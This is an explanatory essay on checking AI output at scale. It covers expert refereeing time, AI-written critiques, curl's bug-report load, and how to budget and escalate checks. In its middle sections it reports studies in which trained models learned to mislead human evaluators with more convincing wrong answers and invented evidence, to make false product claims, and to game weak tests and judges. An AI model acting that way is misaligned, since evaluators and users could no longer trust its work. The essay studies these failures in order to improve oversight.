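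Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved on the day of the announcement. Two days later, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted it. By 22 September, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). In October, Information Age still called it a "claimed solution". The proof has a Lean formalisation and the informal confidence of experts, but no reported acceptance by the institute. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

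The formal statement needs particularly careful checking because similar equations pose different problems. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a related result about the forced Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, and add an outside force. In a formal statement, these equations differ from those in the prize problem by a few terms. A reader has to check that those terms are right and that the definitions of a smooth flow and of its breakdown match the ones in the prize problem.

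Mathematicians also want to know why the result is true. The written proof is 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it would need "some serious re-writing" before it could help the field.

### Where the hours go

The First Proof referees met at Harvard for two days. If all 30 worked eight hours a day, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution, split between two or three people. Solutions could be no longer than 12 pages, so this comes to at least an hour a page. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they tested, wrote its solutions much faster than the referees checked them. It took an average of about 39 minutes on each of the nine that the organisers timed, and all ten cost $117.

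Refereeing the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof would take one person about four weeks of full-time work at an hour a page. This is a rough estimate, since long proofs may be harder to follow and specialists may disagree. Another AI model took 17 hours to formalise the proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. That figure is machine time and doesn't show what the computing cost.

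Formalisation used to be far slower. Mathematicians in the Liquid Tensor Experiment took from December 2020 to July 2022 to formalise a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze. By October 2026, the AI system Axiom Prover had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Those theorems already had published proofs, and people had prepared and corrected the formal statements beforehand, so new results may take longer.

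Reading the formal statement is usually the shortest of the three jobs, but the time depends on the definitions. A theorem about whole numbers uses terms that any mathematician knows, while one about fluid flow may need definitions that fill many pages of code. AI can help by translating the statement back into ordinary notation and searching for discrepancies.

To get a sense of the scale, suppose that each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release has one main result, that refereeing a proof takes 12 expert hours, and that reading a formal statement takes one. The one-hour figure is invented, and the 12-hour estimate comes from proofs much shorter than some in the release.

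| How experts check the results | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Referee every proof | 4,464 |
| Read the statement where there is a Lean proof (42%) and referee the rest | 2,748 |
| Formalise everything with AI, then read every statement | 372 |

Formalising everything would cut the expert time by more than 90%. Even if two experts read each statement and spent three hours on it, the total would be 2,232 hours, half the time needed to referee every proof. These figures cover only the time to check whether the results are correct. Experts would need more time to search for earlier solutions, judge whether the results matter and understand the proofs well enough to use them.

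## How much checking time do AI-written critiques save?

Proof assistants can't check most AI output, such as summaries and legal arguments, but an evaluator can ask another AI model for a critique. This saves time if testing the critique takes less work than finding the flaw without it.

Suppose a summary of a contract gives the notice period as 60 days. If a critique points out that clause 14 gives it as 30 days, any reader can check this in a minute. If the critique is instead that clause 14 is unenforceable, an evaluator with no legal training can only decide whether to believe it. The second critique is just as specific, but it doesn't reduce that evaluator's task from finding a flaw to confirming one.

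### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues compared contractors who looked for flaws in summaries unaided to contractors who also saw up to eight AI-written critiques. The assisted contractors could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

On summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, the assisted contractors found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for the unassisted contractors. They also made more valid criticisms in about the same time, 0.96 per summary compared with 0.62. If both groups spent six minutes per summary, as unassisted contractors did in an earlier run, each valid criticism took 9.7 minutes without assistance and 6.3 minutes with it, a saving of about 35%. The real saving was slightly smaller because the assisted group spent a little longer writing up its extra criticisms.

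The assisted contractors' criticisms were valid almost as often as the unaided group's (71% compared with 73%), according to the people who had written the misleading summaries. But the assisted group made more criticisms overall, so these figures imply that it also made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

Across the whole experiment, minor flaws made up the largest part of the increase, although contractors also found more major and critical ones. The task took people at most about ten minutes, so critiques could save little time. They could save more on harder work, provided the evaluators can still test them.

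### Flaws a model detects but doesn't explain

A critique can't help people find a flaw it leaves out. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models detect more flaws than they describe. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between the answers in two ways. In the first, they used the model's estimate of which answer was less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote critiques of both answers, people judged the critiques, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious valid criticism. If the model's estimates lead to better choices than its critiques, the critiques leave out information that the model has.

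For summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, by about the same margin for small and large models. The estimates also did better on the logical formulas, while the critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The estimates' advantage on summaries may not come from knowledge of particular flaws, since Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries are often poor.

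If an estimate comes without an explanation, the evaluator must search the whole output for the flaw. The estimate can still help an organisation decide which outputs to search first.

### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques on harder material, Python code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF to train a critic based on GPT-4, which they called CriticGPT, and tried it on two kinds of bug:

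- **Inserted bugs.** Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and wrote an explanation of it. They were supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
- **Natural bugs.** These were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had already noticed while rating its answers.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They expect that some people could beat the models, but these reviewers were typical of the contractors who helped train ChatGPT.

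For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, without knowing who had written which. The comparisons included only bugs that the original contractor had caught, so the result may understate how much a critic adds.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. In another part of the study, reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were much more comprehensive than those of unaided reviewers and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the reviewers helped mainly by removing false claims.

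Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of CriticGPT's critiques, but they didn't know which balance between missed bugs and false claims would be best for training.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

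If all these reviews take equally long, finding one bad answer takes about four reviews with the critic and 17 without. Some of this saving comes from using the critic to choose which answers to review, before anyone reads a critique. Contractors may also have agreed too readily with critiques they had just read.

### Deferring to the model instead of checking it

In Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight (Bowman and colleagues), people who could question a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. The study suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model contributed to this. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and proposed that part of the gain may have come simply from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

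An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while a model gets 70% right both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. Alone, the person gets about 48 right and the model 70. If the person accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, they get 79 right without checking anything. If the model is right 98% of the time, the same strategy gets 98.6 right, only 0.6 more than the model alone, and all the remaining mistakes are model errors that the person accepted.

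On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. This fits the simpler explanation but doesn't prove it, because people probably also ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern didn't appear for questions about long stories, where participants couldn't have known the answers beforehand.

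Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

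Final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. About 16 hours of research per person therefore produced no more correct answers than accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer". This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the person searching wouldn't recognise one.

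The research questions were also much less useful than a critique that names a flaw, because each one required a new search. Subject experts thought only 39% of the questions GPT-4 wrote about its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

These participants were mostly checking work outside their own fields, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a lawyer might not be misled in the same way, and a current model might give better guidance. The experiment still shows why an organisation should compare its assisted evaluators with a policy of accepting every answer. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better at the task than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone, but they did better than either alone when the person was better.

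### The price of a false flaw claim

Evaluators also spend time on critiques that turn out to be wrong. If each claimed flaw takes 15 minutes to test and 30% are real, an evaluator spends 15 / 0.3 = 50 minutes for each real flaw. If 75% are real, the time falls to 20 minutes.

A false claim can take longer to check than a true one. A checker may confirm a real bug the first time they run the program, but to reject a false claim they may have to rule out every way it could be true. The last column of this illustration assumes that a false claim takes 45 minutes to check and a true one takes 15.

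| Share of claims that are real | Time per real flaw, if every claim takes 15 minutes | Time per real flaw, if false claims take 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 30% | 50 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5% | 5 hours | 14.5 hours |

A reviewer who finds a flaw every 40 minutes unaided would lose time by using a critic whose claims are right only 30% of the time. The critic could still be worth using if it pointed to flaws the reviewer would never find alone.

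Some false claims will also get past the evaluator. If the nurses in the earlier example tested 100 claimed flaws and 30 were real, they would uphold 21 real ones and seven false ones, so a quarter of the flaws they upheld wouldn't exist.

The same calculation applies to AI reviews of scientific papers. In Litvak's test, one version of GPT-5.5 caught 14 more planted errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but made 477 more comments. At 15 minutes per comment, checking the extra comments would take about 119 hours, or eight and a half hours for each extra error. The time per flaw would be lower if some of the other comments were also right.

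### Bug reports to curl

Outsiders report suspected security vulnerabilities in curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, and a small team has to check whether each one is real. The maintainers have tracked how many are, and Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, has published results from before and after AI-written reports became common.

| Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
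|---|---|---|
| Bug-bounty reports up to October 2024 | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| January to early July 2025 | About 5% | Not given |
| March and April 2026 | 15–16% | Higher than before |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 11% (5 of 45) | 80% (36 of 45) |

Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that each bug-bounty report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Since 5% of reports were genuine, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours per real vulnerability, compared with about 10 to 80 at the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). Some members of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

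It's unclear whether AI caused the whole decline. Stenberg classified about 20% of the 2025 submissions as "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-written reports. Removing them would have raised the share of genuine reports only from 5% to about 6%. He suspected that AI had also written many of the other bad reports, but couldn't tell.

The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026. In March it returned to HackerOne, where it had previously received reports, and found that they had changed. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involved AI, but most were of very high quality. The end of the rewards and better AI models are both plausible reasons for the change, and the figures can't separate their effects.

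Better reports did not reduce the team's total workload, because many more arrived. The project had received about two a week in the first half of 2025, and Stenberg put the 2026 rate at more than one a day. If the work per report stayed the same, each confirmed vulnerability took about two-thirds less work to find, but the team's weekly workload more than tripled. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 to recover. From 26 October, they moved the less serious reports to a public page, partly so that more people could help assess them.

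The maintainers also use AI critics on their own code. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), AI scans led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Both AI tools and human reviewers check proposed changes before the project accepts them.

A critic can be right that a problem exists but wrong about how serious it is. In May 2026, the curl project received a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. The scan also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found hardly any false claims among them.

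A claim is easier to test when it comes with evidence the evaluator can run. On 15 September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported that a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it with curl. The report included a complete software environment for reproducing the problem. According to Stenberg, the curl team confirmed the vulnerability within hours, although it was one of curl's worst in a long time.

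In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent the project 45 more suspected vulnerabilities, again with ways to reproduce them. Forty-one were real problems, but only five counted as vulnerabilities, partly because the project had adopted a stricter definition. One of the 45 reports had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The maintainers needed several days to reach an initial verdict on all 45, because reproducing a program's behavior doesn't show whether that behavior endangers anyone. Stenberg also complained that the reports were too long, and he asks people to begin with a short explanation in their own words.

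## Does training push flaws beyond the evaluator's budget?

Critiques, tools and specialists help evaluators catch more of the flaws in a fixed set of outputs. But when developers train a model on evaluators' judgements, the outputs change. Training reduces the number of flaws that evaluators penalise but leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining flaws are harder to confirm on average. This selection effect occurs even if the model has no intention to deceive.

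### The flaws that survive

Suppose a sample of a model's outputs contains 100 flaws, and evaluators have a few minutes for each output. Suppose also that training removes each kind of flaw in proportion to how often evaluators catch it, and adds no new flaws. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Time to confirm one flaw | Flaws before training | Share evaluators catch | Flaws after training |
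|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 30% | 21 |
| 10 hours | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| All flaws | 100 | 54% | 46 |

After training, the model produces fewer than half as many flaws. But the average time to confirm one has risen from 2.3 hours to 4.8, and the same evaluators would catch only 23% of those that remain. Confirming every flaw would take 221 hours, compared with 232 before training.

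The evaluators' reports would overstate the improvement. The number of flaws they report would fall by 80%, from 54 to about 11, while the true number fell by 54%.

In this example, the evaluators miss fewer flaws than before (35 compared with 46). But training can also add flaws. If evaluators like precise statistics and have no time to check them, a model may learn to invent statistics, which would raise the number of ten-hour flaws above 20.

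*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case with an automated judge in which an error in the test data marked an AI agent wrong for pointing out missing tax clauses. A program searching for better instructions for the agent then deleted its tax-compliance rules, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the task. If the developers had used the faulty label only to measure the agent, it would have distorted one score.

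Training against answer keys also leaves flaws in place, because answer keys don't penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *ContextRL* (2026) reports that about 20,600 of roughly 230,000 responses (8.9%) in one pass through its training data reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A reward model with additional context identified these responses, which a reward based only on the final answer would have reinforced.

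### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained two small models and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which:

- **Question answering.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question.
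- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a set problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

The researchers used automatic rewards in place of people during training. For question answering, they used two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about 2.4 simple tests per program.

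| Task and training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were hardly more accurate. Evaluators caught about 70% of the wrong programs before the training and 52% after it.

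The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase therefore shows that wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing. It can't have come from training fixing the mistakes on easy questions and leaving those on hard ones.

Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first test. In one pair, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator. The trained model's wrong programs were also less readable, so evaluators relied more on their tests. In the question-answering task, the trained models contradicted themselves less and invented more plausible evidence.

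Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators put less effort into checking the trained model's output. Evaluators spent 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 for the untrained model's, and wrote slightly more tests. On the questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the result isn't due to a few easily misled people.

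The researchers also trained models with a reward for true correctness, which for programs meant passing the full set of tests, 34 on average. These models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong outputs much less often than those of models trained on rewards that were easier to obtain. For programming, training with more checking therefore did much less harm to evaluators' judgement than training with less.

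### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems with the question-answering task. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories average about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, the shortened story lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

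Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three combinations of task and reward. They used a newer model, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. The trained model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its reward no longer rose at the expense of its accuracy.

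Chandna and colleagues examined the programming task less closely. Wen and colleagues' training code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but think Wen and colleagues' figures are probably inflated.

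Wen and colleagues said they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real evaluators often can't check a long source. A reward model without the story is a reasonable stand-in for an evaluator who never opens the source, but it is a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, since developers can usually give a reward model the source.

The new experiment didn't have people judge the outputs, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are harder to catch. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and those could be fewer but more convincing than before.

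### Rating advice before its results are known

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experiments on shopping advice. RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased unverified claims, vague wording, empty rhetoric and true statements chosen to mislead.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested giving the evaluator more information. Its AI shopping assistant could see a table of product features that was hidden from the customer, played by another AI model. When the customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation, ratings rose during training while the value of the purchases fell. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of those available did.

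The researchers then told the customer how the purchase had turned out before asking for a rating. With this change, the value of the purchases rose during training. In a separate study, human participants were also more satisfied with the assistants trained this way and made better choices.

The customer needed a fact that wasn't in the conversation, and the researchers could easily supply it because they had invented the products. But for a recommended diet, predicting the outcome may be as hard as judging the advice.

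### Would more time have restored accuracy?

None of these experiments gave people different amounts of time to judge the same trained outputs. Wen and colleagues list as limitations that they didn't vary the evaluators' time or skill. Their models were also far weaker than those of 2026.

Some evidence suggests that more time would have helped the evaluators. Readers without a time limit had established the correct answers to the QuALITY questions, and the full set of tests exposes the faulty programs, so the flaws could be confirmed with more effort. The evaluators also used all or nearly all of their time, which suggests that the limit constrained some of them.

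But the readers who established the correct answers had not first read a persuasive argument for a wrong one. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues did start from an answer that could be wrong, and they were no more accurate than GPT-4 in the end.

The detection curve shows why a single time limit can't settle the question. Suppose evaluators with unlimited time would have caught 90% of the untrained model's wrong programs. The fall in the hit rate from 70% to 52% at ten minutes then has two simple explanations:

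- **Training slowed the evaluators down.** If the plateau is still 90%, they would get back to 70% after about 18 minutes.
- **Training lowered the plateau.** If they work towards it as quickly as before, the plateau is now about 67%, and no amount of extra time would get them back to 70%.

To find out which is right, researchers could randomly assign evaluators 10, 30 or 60 minutes to check programs written before and after training. If the gap in hit rates closed as the time increased, more time would be enough; otherwise, evaluators would need new skills or tools.

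### Rewarding outputs that are easy to check

Training can make outputs harder to check even when the reward is accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

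People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and less accurately than those from before training. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for solutions that a weaker model could check. Each round of this training had three steps:

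1. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that did so.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the next verifier's training data.

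Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged the model's original solutions, and the model was more accurate than it had been at the start. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

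Whether greater legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm an undetected error does. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions, and evaluators catch 40% of the more accurate model's errors and 80% of the more legible model's (these catch rates are invented). The accurate model makes 200 errors and evaluators miss 120 of them, while the legible model makes 400 and they miss 80. However, evaluators have to reject 320 wrong answers from the legible model, compared with 80 from the accurate one, and someone has to redo that work.

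Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learned to solve problems, and the other learned to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The second model received less reward for making a solution convincing when the original answer was wrong. The pair got 56.9% of test problems right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

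Both methods need training problems with known answers. The experiments used only school mathematics, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would also write a legal memo that is easy to check.

### Changing the evaluator during training

Developers can also vary how they judge outputs, for example by running tests on some and sending others to specialists. A flaw that one method misses may then reduce the model's reward under another. This doesn't help with flaws that every method misses, and developers have to use the more demanding method often enough that the reward lost under it outweighs the reward gained under the easier one.

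Suppose an invented statistic gains 1 point when nobody checks it and loses 5 when somebody does. Training then encourages invented statistics if evaluators check fewer than one output in six, and discourages them if evaluators check more. For example, an invented statistic gains 0.4 points on average if they check one output in ten, but loses 0.2 if they check one in five.

Kirchner and colleagues' experiments give some evidence about the effect of changing the evaluator, though their evaluators were AI models. In one version, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier and kept training it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then trained a new verifier on data that included these solutions and started again. In later rounds, the prover generally needed more training before its accuracy collapsed.

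Stronger verifiers were usually harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over rounds of the helpful-and-sneaky training. A verifier that is harder to fool also doesn't necessarily make outputs easier for people to check. In a small pilot study, people were no better at judging solutions from later rounds of the version that rewarded only convincingness, though the researchers warn that the study had design flaws.

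## How should a limited checking budget be spent?

Costly checks must happen often enough to discourage hidden flaws during training, but few developers can afford to run them on every output. A developer must decide how much to spend on each judgement and which outputs to examine closely. Running a cheap check on everything and a costly one on suspicious outputs usually catches far more flaws per dollar than running the costly check on outputs chosen at random. This works only if the cheap check can detect the flaws, so developers also need to run the costly check on some random outputs to find out what the cheap one misses.

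### A budget for each output

In the 2024 essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris argues that the practical limit on checking is usually the budget per action. For example, a company that spends $500,000 a month checking 50,000 code changes by an AI agent has $10 for each change. If a specialist needs a day to confirm a security flaw, at $1,000, that is 100 times the budget per change, although the company could easily afford to investigate any one change.

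Shlegeris is mainly concerned with early AI systems that could transform society without being much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that such a system could take a dangerous action that a check on the usual budget would miss, but implausible that the action would still look harmless if the project spent its entire budget checking it.

Checking is limited by time as well as money. Throughput is the number of judgements a budget buys, and latency is the time each one takes to arrive. A second team of reviewers doubles throughput, but if a check takes two days, an AI agent waiting for approval still waits two days. Latency also matters in training, because a late judgement may concern the output of a model that has since changed.

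How much to spend on each judgement depends on how many judgements a model needs to learn from. Shlegeris suggests that larger models may need fewer, in which case developers should buy far fewer, more expensive ones. For example, $1 million buys 100,000 judgements at $10 each or 1,000 at $1,000 each.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A label is a judgement, such as "this answer is wrong", that a developer uses to train a model. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared cheap and expensive labels on yes-or-no language tasks. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, which came from a small, less accurate model, at 50 cents, 10 cents or 1 cent. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels and then on correct ones, varying the mix.

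With weak labels at 10 cents, the best mix depended on the budget:

- **Up to $64: weak labels only.** The developer can't afford enough labels of either kind for the model to finish learning, so the larger number of weak labels helps more.
- **$256 to $512: a mixture.** The model learns most of what weak labels can teach it, and the rest of the money does more good on correct ones.
- **$1,024 or more: correct labels only.** The developer can afford enough of them to train the model fully.

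These boundaries come from the average of five tasks. The table gives results for three of the tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | Accuracy and best mix, weak labels at 10 cents | Accuracy and best mix, weak labels at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60%, all weak | 50%, all correct |
| $65 | 70%, all weak | 56%, 90% weak |
| $257 | 77%, 90% weak | 63%, 90% weak |
| $1,025 | 82%, 30% weak | 80%, all correct |
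| $4,097 | 87%, all correct | 87%, all correct |

The mixes are shares of the number of labels, and weak labels took a smaller share of the money. With a $257 budget, 90% of the labels were weak, but at 10 cents each they took only about half the money. With a $1,025 budget, 30% were weak, and they took about 4% of the money.

The budgets leave out the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the weak model, which would have cost $8,000 at their prices. A developer without a cheap source of labels would have to pay for one first. The experiments also covered only yes-or-no tasks and didn't test what it takes to reach accuracy above 99%.

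Results for larger models give some support to Shlegeris's suggestion. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels were enough to draw out most of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge, but they did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's earlier training may have made the exam especially easy for the model.

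Later work also finds that having more labels can partly make up for their lower quality. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) trained four models on 1,497 human labels or the same number of AI labels. The human labels gave F1 scores about 3 points higher. With 11,451 AI labels, the gap narrowed to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and the whole AI labelling process cost less than 70 cents. For search systems, *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports that a fixed number of labels is more useful when spread over many queries than when concentrated on a few.

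More labels help in these experiments because weak labels are right often enough to improve the model. But if a cheap labeller can't detect a flaw, it will label the flawed output as sound, however many labels the developer buys.

### Checking suspicious outputs more closely

A developer who uses escalation runs a cheap check on every output and a costly one on those the cheap check flags. The expected cost per output is:

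c₁ + q·c₂

Here c₁ is the price of the cheap check, c₂ is the price of the costly one, and q is the share of outputs escalated to the costly one. If the cheap check costs $2, the costly one costs $250 and 3% of outputs need both, the average cost per output is $9.50.

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) shows that, for teams of AI agents that review one another's work, escalation costs less than a full review of everything when c₁ < (1 − q)c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of a full review, and q is the share of outputs escalated. With these prices, that holds even if the cheap check escalates 99% of outputs. Escalating the right outputs is therefore harder than saving money.

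Many systems escalate when an AI judge is unsure of its verdict, but such judges are often overconfident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used human judgements to set how confident each judge had to be before the system accepted its verdict. Smaller, cheaper models went first, and GPT-4 took over when they weren't confident enough. In a test on chatbot answers, the system judged 79% of cases and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. The smaller models decided 88% of the cases it judged.

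In a test on summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people. Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value met that target in only 42% of runs. Their method met it in 91% of runs but left 44% of the summaries unjudged. The method's guarantee covers average agreement with people, so it does not protect against flaws that people also miss, and rare flaws could go undetected without lowering the average much.

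Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether fact-checking is more accurate when people handle the cases an AI is least sure about. They had an AI system and human raters check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

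At roughly the pace of the study's human raters, checking 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, and checking all the sentences would take about 420. Checking the rest too would make the results worse if human verdicts replaced the AI's everywhere. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the human raters saw the AI system's search results and selected evidence without its verdict. Seeing the verdict and confidence score made the raters rely on the system too much.

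Escalation can also save expert labels. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) used a model's labels for articles where the model was confident and expert labels for the rest. On a media-bias task, this saved 14% of the expert labels with one model and 8% with another, at an error rate of about 4%. Choosing between the two models for each article raised the saving to 42%, with slightly more errors.

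### Too many escalations

People can review only so much carefully, so escalating almost every action to them may not be the safest policy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful as the workload grows. Escalating too little lets dangerous actions through unseen, and escalating too much leads the reviewer to approve them without proper scrutiny. The safest escalation rate in the model is therefore below 100%. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and the paper doesn't test it on people.

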